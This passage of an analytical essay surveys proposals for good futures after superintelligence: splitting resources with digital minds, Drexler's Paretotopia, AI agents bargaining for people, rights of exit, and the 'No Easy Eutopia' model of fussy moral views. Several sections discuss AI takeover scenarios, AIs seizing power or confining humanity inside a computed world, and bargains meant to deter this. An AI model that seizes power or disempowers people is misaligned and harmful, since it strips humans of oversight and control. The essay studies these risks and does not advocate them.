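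### Dividing the universe on purpose

People may not have to rely on an AI's charity if they settle how resources will be divided while they still have something to offer. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020 draft, published as a book chapter in 2021), Shulman and Bostrom ask how humans could live alongside AIs that are conscious and have interests of their own. Some of these AIs might be what they call super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people and feel pleasures that no human brain can produce.

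A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would conclude that humans should hand everything over to digital minds and perish. Shulman and Bostrom compare that policy with giving everything to humans, and with a split of 99.99% for digital minds and 0.01% for humans. The utilitarian should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, the split may be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

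For illustration, suppose that total resources grow ten-billion-fold. Humans would then have

10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000

times what humanity has today, and the digital minds would have given up one part in ten thousand. The 90% figure depends on how quickly people stop caring about more. If every tenfold increase in wealth were equally welcome, the split would give humans six such increases out of a possible ten, or 60% of the gain. Someone would have to lose interest in wealth faster than that to reach 90%. Many people probably would, since it is hard to say what an ordinary person would do with even a thousand times the world's present resources.

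The split could also help avoid a fight. Suppose each side scores its own favourite policy as 1 and the other side's as 0. Humans score the split at 0.9, so they should accept it unless their chance of winning everything is above 90%. The digital minds score it at 0.9999, so they should accept it unless their chance is above 99.99%. Any damage from a fight would make the split better still. Even if humans had only a very small chance of winning, the digital minds would have a selfish reason to agree, at least if they want well-being or something else they can produce more of with more resources. An AI that disliked the existence of humans would not score the split this way.

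### Whether the terms would hold

That small chance is most valuable before humans sign an agreement, and it may soon disappear. Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards.

Humans have leverage at present because they own the computers and can decide which AIs to build and run. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes using this leverage for the reverse bargain, in which humans grant AIs something small. If an AI ends up with an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into a hostile one. An AI treated this way might have less reason to seize power, but it would have no obligation to return the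 favour once it no longer needed the developers.

Later on, humans would need someone else to enforce the terms. Greenblatt considers outsiders, such as aliens whom the AIs eventually meet and who might pay to have humans kept alive. His sceptical reader answered that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for losing them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would design later generations to want the same. This is the most promising answer, but it requires people to already know how to build AI with lasting values, so the settlement can't substitute for alignment.

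Property law might protect humans' share for a while. AIs would probably need rules of ownership among themselves, and might hesitate to weaken them by robbing humans. But past societies often protected insiders' property while taking property from outsiders. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control an ever-growing share of real resources, which is a much gloomier view than Nesov's.

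Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly and soon form a huge majority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle that majority to rewrite the property system. Equal treatment would not protect humans either, because an equal basic income for every mind would fall towards what a digital mind needs to live on, which may be far below what a human needs. If eight billion humans kept a 0.01% share, each would have more than each digital mind once there were over 80 trillion digital minds. Humans would then be claiming a special privilege, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar claims to justify oppression.

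*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some special rules for digital minds could be fair. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely limit births or make parents post a bond, and if people could copy themselves, a voter might have to share one vote with the copies. Such rules would treat digital minds as people would treat one another in the same position. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper conflates two ideas, a single being that benefits more than a human and a crowd that outweighs humans by its size. Limits on copying can keep a crowd small but do nothing about the claims of one being with an enormous capacity for happiness.

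Building minds that willingly protect human privileges raises a moral problem, since most people would object to parents who engineered a child to agree with them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild preference for respecting humans need not cause it inner conflict. They also point out that societies already look after minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

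A safe share would also have to stay safe for an extremely long time. If, for illustration, the arrangement had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years. For the share to stay safe that long, the risk would need to keep falling, or the terms would need to become practically impossible to change.

### Whether dependent people can flourish

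Humans under such a settlement would rely on beings they could not resist. Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that this need not take away their control over their own lives. Just as the laws of physics carry out everything a person does while she still makes her own decisions, a superintelligence could run her world without making her choices for her. He proposes to test whether a choice is really hers by considering the many ways her life could have gone without anyone rewriting her mind, including lives with no superintelligence. What she would decide across those lives counts as her own view. A superintelligence can't supply the answer for her, because a decision it had shaped too much would no longer be hers.

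A reader warned in reply that people may defer to the AI so often that they never develop skills such as controlling their impulses. Nesov's argument shows that people could in principle depend on an AI and still direct their own lives, but not that they would keep practising self-direction. This risk is partly the same as the problem of lost purpose.

Ordinary people already depend on farmers, doctors and power stations that they could not replace, and many of them flourish. But those farmers and doctors also depend on other people. Some political philosophers have long argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A division of resources would leave people freer than simple charity would, since they could govern their own territory and make their own mistakes there. They might have less control than this suggests, however. In the replies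 to his earlier essay, Nesov says that AIs might make humanity harmless by giving it no direct access to the physical world, so that people would live inside a world the AIs compute.

### How good the settlement would be

A division agreed in advance could be very good for the people alive at the time. They would be immensely rich, and if the terms held, they would control their own affairs, unlike people in the imagined future where elections continue but voters have no power. Humanity would still no longer direct the course of history, which would be a loss to anyone who wanted it to. Receiving a share after a takeover would be far worse for the people alive at the time, because Greenblatt estimates that about half of them would die, and rebuilding humanity from archives would not help the dead.

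If we judge the future by human values, no matter who is there to enjoy it, its value again depends almost entirely on whether the 99.99% that humans don't keep goes to happy digital minds or to something like paperclips.

Assessments differ most under the strictest standard, which requires a future as good as anything achievable. Suppose humans' small share is as good as it can be and the rest is worthless. That future, like the society that never spreads beyond the Solar System, scores close to zero if value keeps growing with resources and far higher if value has a ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares firmly take the demanding view, saying in a footnote to their reply that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people inside were happy.

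## The view that abundance and freedom would be enough

Many people would count a future as a success if everyone in it was safe, rich and free, even if humanity never used most of the galaxies it could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one such future, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

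Easygoing liberalism is their name for the moral view on which this future is at least mostly great, meaning it has at least half the value of a best feasible future. On this view, it's important that people get to live the lives they want, and which lives they choose doesn't matter much.

One attraction of this view is that nobody has to know what the best life is. If a planner builds a whole society around a mistaken ideal, everyone suffers. In a free society, someone who is wrong about how to live mostly harms herself, and she can change her mind after seeing how others live. There is some historical support for being cautious about planning a society around one ideal. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill observes that writers since Plato have designed perfect societies that now look dystopian.

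Easygoing liberalism also avoids the conclusion, which most people would probably reject, that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject easygoing liberalism because they think a contented society could have grave moral flaws that its members don't notice. They admit, though, that their own position isn't intuitively obvious.

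An easygoing liberal may see the present world as flawed but think that greater wealth and knowledge will soon remove most of its flaws. People with more specific ideals can't be so relaxed. On some religious and conservative views, technological progress could keep eroding virtuous or spiritually enlightened ways of living, even if everyone were happy and free.

Someone who shares these values still needs a reason to expect such a future, because it would require rich and powerful groups to stop fighting and leave one another free.

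### Why abundance could make conflict a bad bargain

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He developed his answer in a 2024 article with the same title. With fixed resources, one side can gain only if another loses, but enormous growth lets everyone gain and makes getting a decent share matter much more than getting the largest one. Drexler calls a reachable future "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

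A simple model, which is not Drexler's own, shows how growth changes the decision to fight. Two countries each have half of the world's resources. If they cooperate, the total grows by a factor g and each keeps half. If one country tries to take 90% and succeeds, it gets 1.8g times what it has now. If it fails, the growth never happens and both keep what they started with. Suppose each doubling of wealth is equally welcome. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than

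ln(g) / ln(1.8g)

The last column of the table shows the same threshold for a country that values every extra unit of resources equally, however much it already has.

| Growth in total resources | Chance of success needed if each doubling is equally welcome | Chance needed if each extra unit is equally welcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |
| 1 billion times | 97% | 56% |

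The first kind of country might reasonably gamble on taking most of it if growth were modest, but would have to be almost certain of winning if growth were thousandfold. War would usually leave the loser worse off than before, making it still less attractive. Drexler thinks people's preferences favour peace even more than the "each doubling" rule implies. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be far keener to double that than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million.

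Some disputes would disappear under these conditions. Suppose a country wants to dam a river to irrigate its fields, but farmers downstream in another country need the water. Today, any water one side uses is lost to the other, and both may threaten war. If AI makes energy and desalination very cheap, the first country can build its dam and pay for desalination plants on the other's coast. The farmers get as much water as before, and neither side has to concede the other's right to the river.

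The argument also requires that attacks usually fail. If an attacker had a 95% chance of winning, thousandfold growth would not deter it. Drexler asserts that people can make defence secure even when resources are very unequal, but he doesn't argue for this in the article and says the topic needs more investigation.

### Deals negotiated by AI representatives

People may never make a deal that would benefit everyone, because finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing them takes too much effort. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes that AI could lower them enough for this to happen routinely. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

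In his main example, everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A family whose child has asthma would set a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A truck's agent would either pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the other agents would drop their prices to clear the road.

With invented numbers, suppose the fumes from one trip do $10 of harm to the street's residents, and a detour would cost the trucking company $6. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck takes the detour. If the company has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it $7 to take the detour. The air is equally clean either way, but in the second case the residents are poorer. If they can afford only $4 between them, the truck drives through, although the fumes are just as bad for the child.

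Krier acknowledges this problem. He says that deciding who starts with which rights is a constitutional choice that agents can't make for people. He also notes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have already established and let democratic politics change them. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he suggests giving everyone an equal vote, whatever their wealth.

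Easy bargaining also needs protection against people who hold out for absurd sums. When a developer wants to build on a street, Krier would have each homeowner privately tell a shared program the least they would accept. The program would make the developer one offer for the group, and if the developer accepted, every homeowner would receive the same price. Exaggerating would therefore mostly risk losing the deal. A homeowner who still tried to block the project by claiming that her house was worth $10 million might have to pay tax on that amount.

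Economists and research funders take the general idea seriously. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets, and that the results will depend partly on whether agents can work across platforms. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisages agents that negotiate and check agreements cheaply on people's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned experiment in which agents introduce people at an event, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. This is a much easier test than negotiation between hostile states, because the participants choose to attend the same event.

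Some obstacles are useful, however. One of Krier's readers pointed out that effort can show how much a person wants something. AI now lets applicants send tailored CVs with almost no effort, so employers have more trouble finding the people who really want the job.

### Disputes that remain

Suppose two religious groups claim the same hill as their holiest place. With enough wealth, each group could have a perfect copy of the hill, but neither wants a copy. If both mainly want to pray there, their agents might agree on alternate days. If each believes the other's presence defiles the hill, no timetable would satisfy both, and an offer of money may be an insult. A lottery would treat them equally, but both would have to accept it beforehand and the losers would have to respect the result. Greater wealth might make the losers more comfortable, but it would also make better weapons affordable.

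Competition for status is similar, since only one person can be the most admired musician in a city. Drexler thinks abundance helps to some extent, because everyone can have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal. A free society could also have many separate contests, so people who lost at one could try another. But he acknowledges that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. Growth can't satisfy that desire without reducing somebody else's control over their own life.

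In the two-country model, a country that cares only about its share would gain nothing from growth. It would try to take 90% however small its chance of success, because failure would leave it with the half it already has. A country that values every extra unit equally is less reckless, but the last column of the table shows that it would gamble whenever it had at least a 56% chance of winning, however large the future economy became. Both results assume that an attacker can't lose what it already has, so a credible threat to take something away could change them.

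Actors with limitless wants can still be good trading partners while there are unused resources to divide. People who want a quiet life on Earth could agree to let someone else have distant galaxies. The difficulty returns once everything has an owner and an actor with limitless wants can only want what others are using. Easygoing liberals can therefore tolerate some people with limitless wants, as long as everyone else together stays strong enough to restrain them.

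### What the leaders of AI companies promise

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is the best-known optimistic account from an AI company. Amodei thought a century of progress compressed into five to ten years could bring cures for most diseases, treatments for mental illness, faster growth in poor countries and stronger democratic institutions. He warned that sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort, but thought people could find purpose in projects they love without being the best at anything.

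In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls such promises "a far cry from a complete positive vision" because AGI would transform society, not just make it richer and healthier. If AI cured cancer and supplied unlimited clean energy, people would still have to decide who controlled the AI and what would happen if its owners ignored the law. The cures would also lead to further choices. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that rapid medical progress might allow people to live much longer, become more intelligent or run as software. He adds that attempts to make people smarter could make them unstable or hungry for power.

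Amodei devotes much of that later essay to power. He shares the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most people. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to roughly $600 billion today. He puts Elon Musk's at about $700 billion and thinks AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions. In February he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was becoming concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

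He recommends progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and more giving by the rich. He and his co-founders at Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He sees these measures as ways to buy time, and hopes that AI will eventually help restructure markets so that they work for everyone. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That gives them a good reason to act now, but they would have little reason to heed the warning once ordinary people had lost their leverage.

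### The years before abundance arrives

Drexler's argument is strongest if people make a single choice while expecting a thousandfold gain, but the gain might arrive over decades. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take between 38 and 72 years. If leaders looked only one year ahead and expected 20% growth, they would, by the formula above, gamble on taking 90% if their chance of success was better than 24%. Drexler says that a series of small decisions is different from one large one, and that the incentives change only if people understand the prospects in advance.

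A country's best chance to overpower its rivals may also come before AI has made anyone rich. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. Countries that expect this have a reason to rush or to sabotage one another, even if they would all be satisfied with a modest share later. A stable balance between countries might still not protect their citizens, since each government could use its AI to repress its own people.

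People with a head start could also use it to make better deals. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill warns that whoever spends the most on computing power will have access to greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. Krier is more hopeful, noting that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. He proposes that governments provide everyone with a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders, or give people computing credits to spend as they like. Either might be enough for a dispute over parking, where a cleverer agent could gain little more, but would help less in a negotiation over the ownership of a new industry, where better analysis could be worth billions.

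Few optimistic proposals explain how society would get through this period. One attempt is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the team behind the forecast "AI 2027" published in July 2026. In *AI 2040*, a forum thread about the scenario, Tremlett (2026) describes it as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence. A commenter wondered who such scenarios are for and doubted that politicians would care about them.

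### A right to leave

Freedom also needs protection from people who want to impose their own idea of a good society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia", a framework where communities could pursue very different ideals, as long as everyone was free to leave. As MacAskill notes, Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar. One community might farm without machines, and another might spend its time in virtual worlds. If a community's leaders treated people badly, its members could go elsewhere. This would give the leaders a reason to stop, and those who left would escape the harm even if the leaders continued.

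A right to leave a community does little for someone who can't use it. A young woman in a strict religious community, for example, may have no money, no useful skills and no idea what life is like outside. Abundance could solve much of this by giving her an income wherever she lives and an AI tutor to prepare her for the move. But another community would still have to admit her, and she might never see her parents again, a loss no income would make up for.

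Digital minds make the right to leave a community harder to protect. A community could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives went, and the right would then do nothing for them. Whoever protected that right would need some control over which minds people may create, which is a much greater power than they would need to keep borders open. Distance also weakens the right, because someone who sets out for a settlement a thousand light years away can't know what sort of society will be there when she arrives. And people may give up a way of life without anyone forcing them, because those who keep it fall behind in competition.

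### The enforcer that nobody can leave

If a community stops its members from leaving, someone stronger has to make it let them go. Krier's bargains also need an enforcer, since a trucking company might refuse to pay what its agent promised. He gives this job to the state, which would also define basic rights and prohibit anything that could cause a catastrophe, such as making a deadly pathogen. But a community that could leave the enforcer's jurisdiction could trap its members, so there must be at least one authority that no community can escape.

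Ordinary states already work roughly like this, and many of them protect freedom fairly well. After AGI, the enforcer might have to restrain communities with superintelligent AI of their own, which would require enormous power. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power tomorrow, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. In response, Krier proposes making theft and bribery easier to see, and automating audits and the monitoring of officials. These measures would help against a corrupt official who feared courts or voters, but would do little against rulers who controlled the AI that performed the audits.

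Even an honest enforcer would have to make choices that some people rejected. Suppose a community's school teaches children that outsiders are wicked and that leaving is unforgivable. If the enforcer closes the school, it imposes its own values on the parents. If it does nothing, the children may grow up unable to make a real choice about whether to leave. Easygoing liberals need an answer to such questions that applies to everybody, even though they don't need a single plan for how everyone should live.

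The enforcer's rules would also have to last without becoming impossible to correct. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits Nozick's framework with AGI in mind. In one subsection, Aaron Aggarwal contrasts takeover by a single culture with what he calls "meta-dystopian enclosure". A constitution that people can amend only with very broad agreement might avoid both dangers. If amendment were too easy, a temporary majority could abolish the right to leave, but if it were too hard, people might be unable to fix bad definitions of harm or personhood inherited from their ancestors. Existing constitutions have had to strike this balance too, but none with AI systems among the parties it governs.

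## The view that only a few futures come close to the best

Suppose the enforcer is honest, people can leave any community they dislike, and the whole world becomes rich, free and peaceful. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this common-sense utopia could still fall far short of what people might have achieved. They call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if very few do. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy.

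*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to get there if the island is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if it can send out several boats. The paper is only about the size of the island. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what share of futures would be mostly great if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. They call a view of what is good "fussy" if, on that view, the share is very low, say below 1%. People could still reach a small island by aiming for it, but whether they would is a separate question.

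### Flaws that nobody notices

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. Often even the victims didn't realise these practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame people's beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, so wealth alone might not have ended them.

They think the present is similar. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. People who don't care about animals tend to see a different catastrophe. Someone who thinks abortion is murder counts over 70 million killings a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. Someone who cares equally about people in every country sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases.

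Wealth might fix much of this, as easygoing liberals expect. Cheap meat grown without animals could end factory farming even if nobody changed their mind about animals, and a rich enough world could vaccinate every child. So Moorhouse and MacAskill need examples of flaws that would remain even if everyone were rich and had most of what they wanted.

One example is the treatment of digital minds, which may one day greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them like any other software, the digital minds may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. Switching one off might count as a death, and owning one might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. But if digital minds could vote, their numbers might soon give them control of most of society, and the future would then lose almost all its value if human values are distinctively important. Compromises are possible,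 such as the limits on copying that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, but choosing one still means deciding how much each kind of mind matters.

People would also need to know what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only feelings matter. Others think knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty make a life better in themselves, or that a life goes well when people get what they want. These theories rarely lead to different advice today, because money, health and education are good for people according to all of them. A civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between them. It might create beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends and never learn anything. If only feelings matter, a galaxy of scientists and artists wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss, but if other things matter too, the blissful beings may have missed nearly everything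 worth having. A note in Moorhouse and MacAskill's forum version of the essay compares such theories to curves drawn through the same few points, which stay close together near those points but may go in wildly different directions beyond them.

The allocation of space is a third example, and mistakes there could be especially hard to correct. The first settlers of other star systems might be able to keep them permanently, because distant systems may be easy to defend. A first-come, first-served rule could therefore give almost everything to a few people. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would be fairer, but many owners would have no use for a galaxy and some might use theirs to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave nearly all of space untouched, but someone who thinks a planet of happy people is better than bare rock would see that as wasting most of the opportunity.

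Even the ideal number of people is controversial. In an invented example, one future has 10 billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each, and another has a trillion people with 5 units each. Adding up the wellbeing gives 1 trillion units for the small population and 5 trillion for the large one. But some philosophers count only the amount by which each person's wellbeing exceeds a critical level, and subtract any shortfall. If that level is 10, the small population is worth 900 billion units and the large one is worth minus 5 trillion. Everyone in both populations could be glad to be alive, so nobody would have an obvious reason to complain.

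These examples are good evidence that no policy is safe on every reasonable moral view, but weaker evidence that a free society would lose most of the available value, because it might pursue several ideals at once. If it split its resources equally between blissful minds and curious ones, it could get about half of the possible value on either theory, which is just enough to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill could answer that there are many more than two ideals, and that an equal split among ten would give each only a tenth of the resources.

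On this view, a rich and free world is far from the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that it seems close because judgements about utopia may shift in the way that personal desires do. People often think their lives would be nearly ideal if they had one more thing, and then they get it and want something else. This is a fairly weak argument, because people who become dissatisfied with whatever they have may be dissatisfied even when little is missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that the comparison could mislead, because the members of a mediocre future might be perfectly content, especially if they had designed themselves or their children to be.

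### Multiplying the factors

One flaw can do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Happiness, freedom and diversity might each be worth much less without the others, so a world of happy, free clones could be far from ideal. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, points out that ten factors at 0.9 each, which sounds nearly perfect, multiply to only 0.35.

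Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the idea with a toy model. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and how one factor turns out has no bearing on the others. With five factors,

value = a × b × c × d × e

The five factors each average 0.5, so the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, which scores about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model.

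To be mostly great, a future would need half of that, or 0.24. Five factors at 0.75 would be just about enough, but a single factor at 0.2 would rule it out, even if the other four were perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say how many futures would pass, but their assumptions imply about 1.6%. The first row of the table gives this figure. The other rows, which are not from their essay, change the assumptions one at a time.

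| How five factors determine the value of a future | Average value | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Futures with at least half of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply independent factors, each between 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Multiply independent factors, each between 0.5 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Multiply factors that always have the same score as one another | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
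| Take the lowest of the independent factors | 0.17 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Take the average of the independent factors | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The essay elsewhere places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, not the 99.9th. Using that benchmark in the original model would raise the best score to about 0.64 and lower the share of mostly-great futures to about 0.6%. So five factors are just about enough to make a view fussy by the 1% standard, but only if they are independent, multiply together, and could each easily go very badly.

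It is hard to say whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that personal wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of several advantages, but this doesn't show that moral goods combine in the same way. Their comparison with individual lives is a closer analogy. Someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression may have a life nearer to the average than to the best. That is plausible, but it fits the fourth row of the table just as well. In that row, a future is only as good as its weakest factor, and a mostly-great future is about six times as likely.

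Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because the same governments, companies and voters may decide how to treat digital minds, how to divide up space and which lives to create. A society that thinks carefully about one of these questions will probably think carefully about the others, and a dictator who gets one badly wrong may get them all wrong. In comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay, Moorhouse (finm) noted that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if no factor improves on average. In the table, the average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17 when the factors move together.

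In the same discussion, Carl Shulman raised a problem for anyone who wants to act on the model. If value depends on getting a great many factors right, someone who fixes one of them still leaves the rest wrong. She might make the future ten times more valuable and only raise it from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth. Shulman thinks it is far more valuable to protect the worlds that would otherwise get everything right, which could happen, for instance, because wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining help people solve all their problems together. Preventing an erratic dictator from taking over such a world could save nearly all of its future value.

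MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. Someone could also make a large difference in a world that has everything right except one thing. If four factors are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.1, the future is worth about 0.07, and raising the fifth to 0.9 makes it worth 0.59. MacAskill accepts Shulman's argument for worlds that go well because people work out what is best and pursue it. He doesn't think it works for worlds that go well merely because morality is forgiving. It isn't clear that half of the best possible value on a forgiving view matters as much as half on a demanding one.

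The number of factors therefore matters a lot, and nobody knows it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a 2026 review, argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have about a hundred-billion-billionth of the value of a near-best one. It concludes that improving the future might be astronomically more important than surviving. Shulman's objection is a good reason not to draw that conclusion, since nobody could fix hundreds of separate factors.

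The review also objects that no future in the model scores below zero. People might spread suffering wild animals across the universe, or fill it with mistreated digital minds, and such a future could be worse than extinction. This is a real gap, and allowing negative factors would not fix it, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a future with two terrible flaws would count as good. In draft work, MacAskill tentatively estimates that under moral uncertainty suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. But he thinks people are more likely to miss chances to create good things than to create bad things, and he suspects that working on the missed chances is usually better.

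### Views on which more is always better

The toy model is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that easygoing views are implausible. To do this, they sort moral views by how much good people can do with more resources. On linear views, doubling resources can double the value, however much there is already. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness usually hold a linear view.

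On such views, scale alone means that few futures come close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Nesov's figure is four billion, but the argument works with either. If people built an ideal society throughout the Milky Way and nobody did anything especially good with the other galaxies, the result would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, around a single star, would be worth far less.

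Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because people would also have to use the galaxies well. On a linear view, a future's score is roughly the share of all resources that people use multiplied by how good their use is compared with the best one. If they used 80% of resources in a way that was 60% as good as the best use, the future would score 0.48. How easily people could reach 0.5 depends on whether ordinary good uses are nearly as valuable as the best.

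Moorhouse and MacAskill think most futures are probably much worse than the best ones. Wealth, city size and book popularity have fat-tailed distributions, meaning a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. The value of experiences may be distributed in a similar way. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but add that they had very similar brains. Other kinds of mind might be capable of experiences that surpass these by as much as these surpass a pleasant afternoon.

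Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a 2023 survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, in which over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the value of different futures, because people were comparing memories and an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as good. Without relying on the survey, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that someone who thinks value might have a fat tail has to allow for uses of resources that are vastly better than ordinary ones. These uses can account for most of the value she expects, even if she doubts they exist.

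On a linear view, each region of space contributes separately to the value of the future, at least at large scales. So there would almost certainly be one most valuable way to arrange matter, and the best future would repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone who thinks variety matters even between distant galaxies has a reason to reject linear views.

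A more common reason to reject linear views is what they imply about gambles. Suppose people could choose between common-sense utopia for certain and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly better, although it would almost certainly kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that this looks fanatical and gives people a reason to look for a view on which value has an upper limit.

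They say little about views between these two, on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly. They think such views share most of the problems of both. Some of these views could be fairly easygoing, though. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of ideally settled stars added the same amount of value. There are about 10^22 stars within reach (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), so going from one star to all of them takes 22 such increases. Reaching a perfect Milky Way takes almost 12, slightly more than half, so a perfect Milky Way could be mostly great. A common-sense utopia around one star would still score close to zero.

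### Views on which value has a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether a ceiling on value makes a near-best future much easier to reach depends on what the ceiling applies to and how people count bad things. If a common-sense utopia gets most of the way to the ceiling, losing the other galaxies hardly matters.

The most natural ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total value only slightly, and over such a small range any smooth curve is almost a straight line. Extra money matters less to people the richer they are, but a billionaire's second extra pound is worth almost exactly as much to her as her first. Similarly, humanity's second galaxy would add almost exactly as much value as its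 first, so the view would be as demanding in practice as a linear one. The argument requires many alien civilisations to exist somewhere, but they need not be close enough for us to meet.

To avoid it, the ceiling has to apply to humanity's own contribution. But a view like this can conflict with caring about total value. Suppose distant aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Under plan A, humanity adds 6 units in either case, for a total of 6 or 16. Under plan B, humanity adds 17 units if the aliens created nothing and adds nothing if they created 10, for a total of 17 or 10. Plan B is clearly better for the universe, because its worse total is higher than plan A's (10 against 6) and so is its better total (17 against 16). But if humanity's contribution counts only up to a ceiling of 10, plan A is worth 6 and plan B is worth an average of 5, so plan A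 is better on this view.

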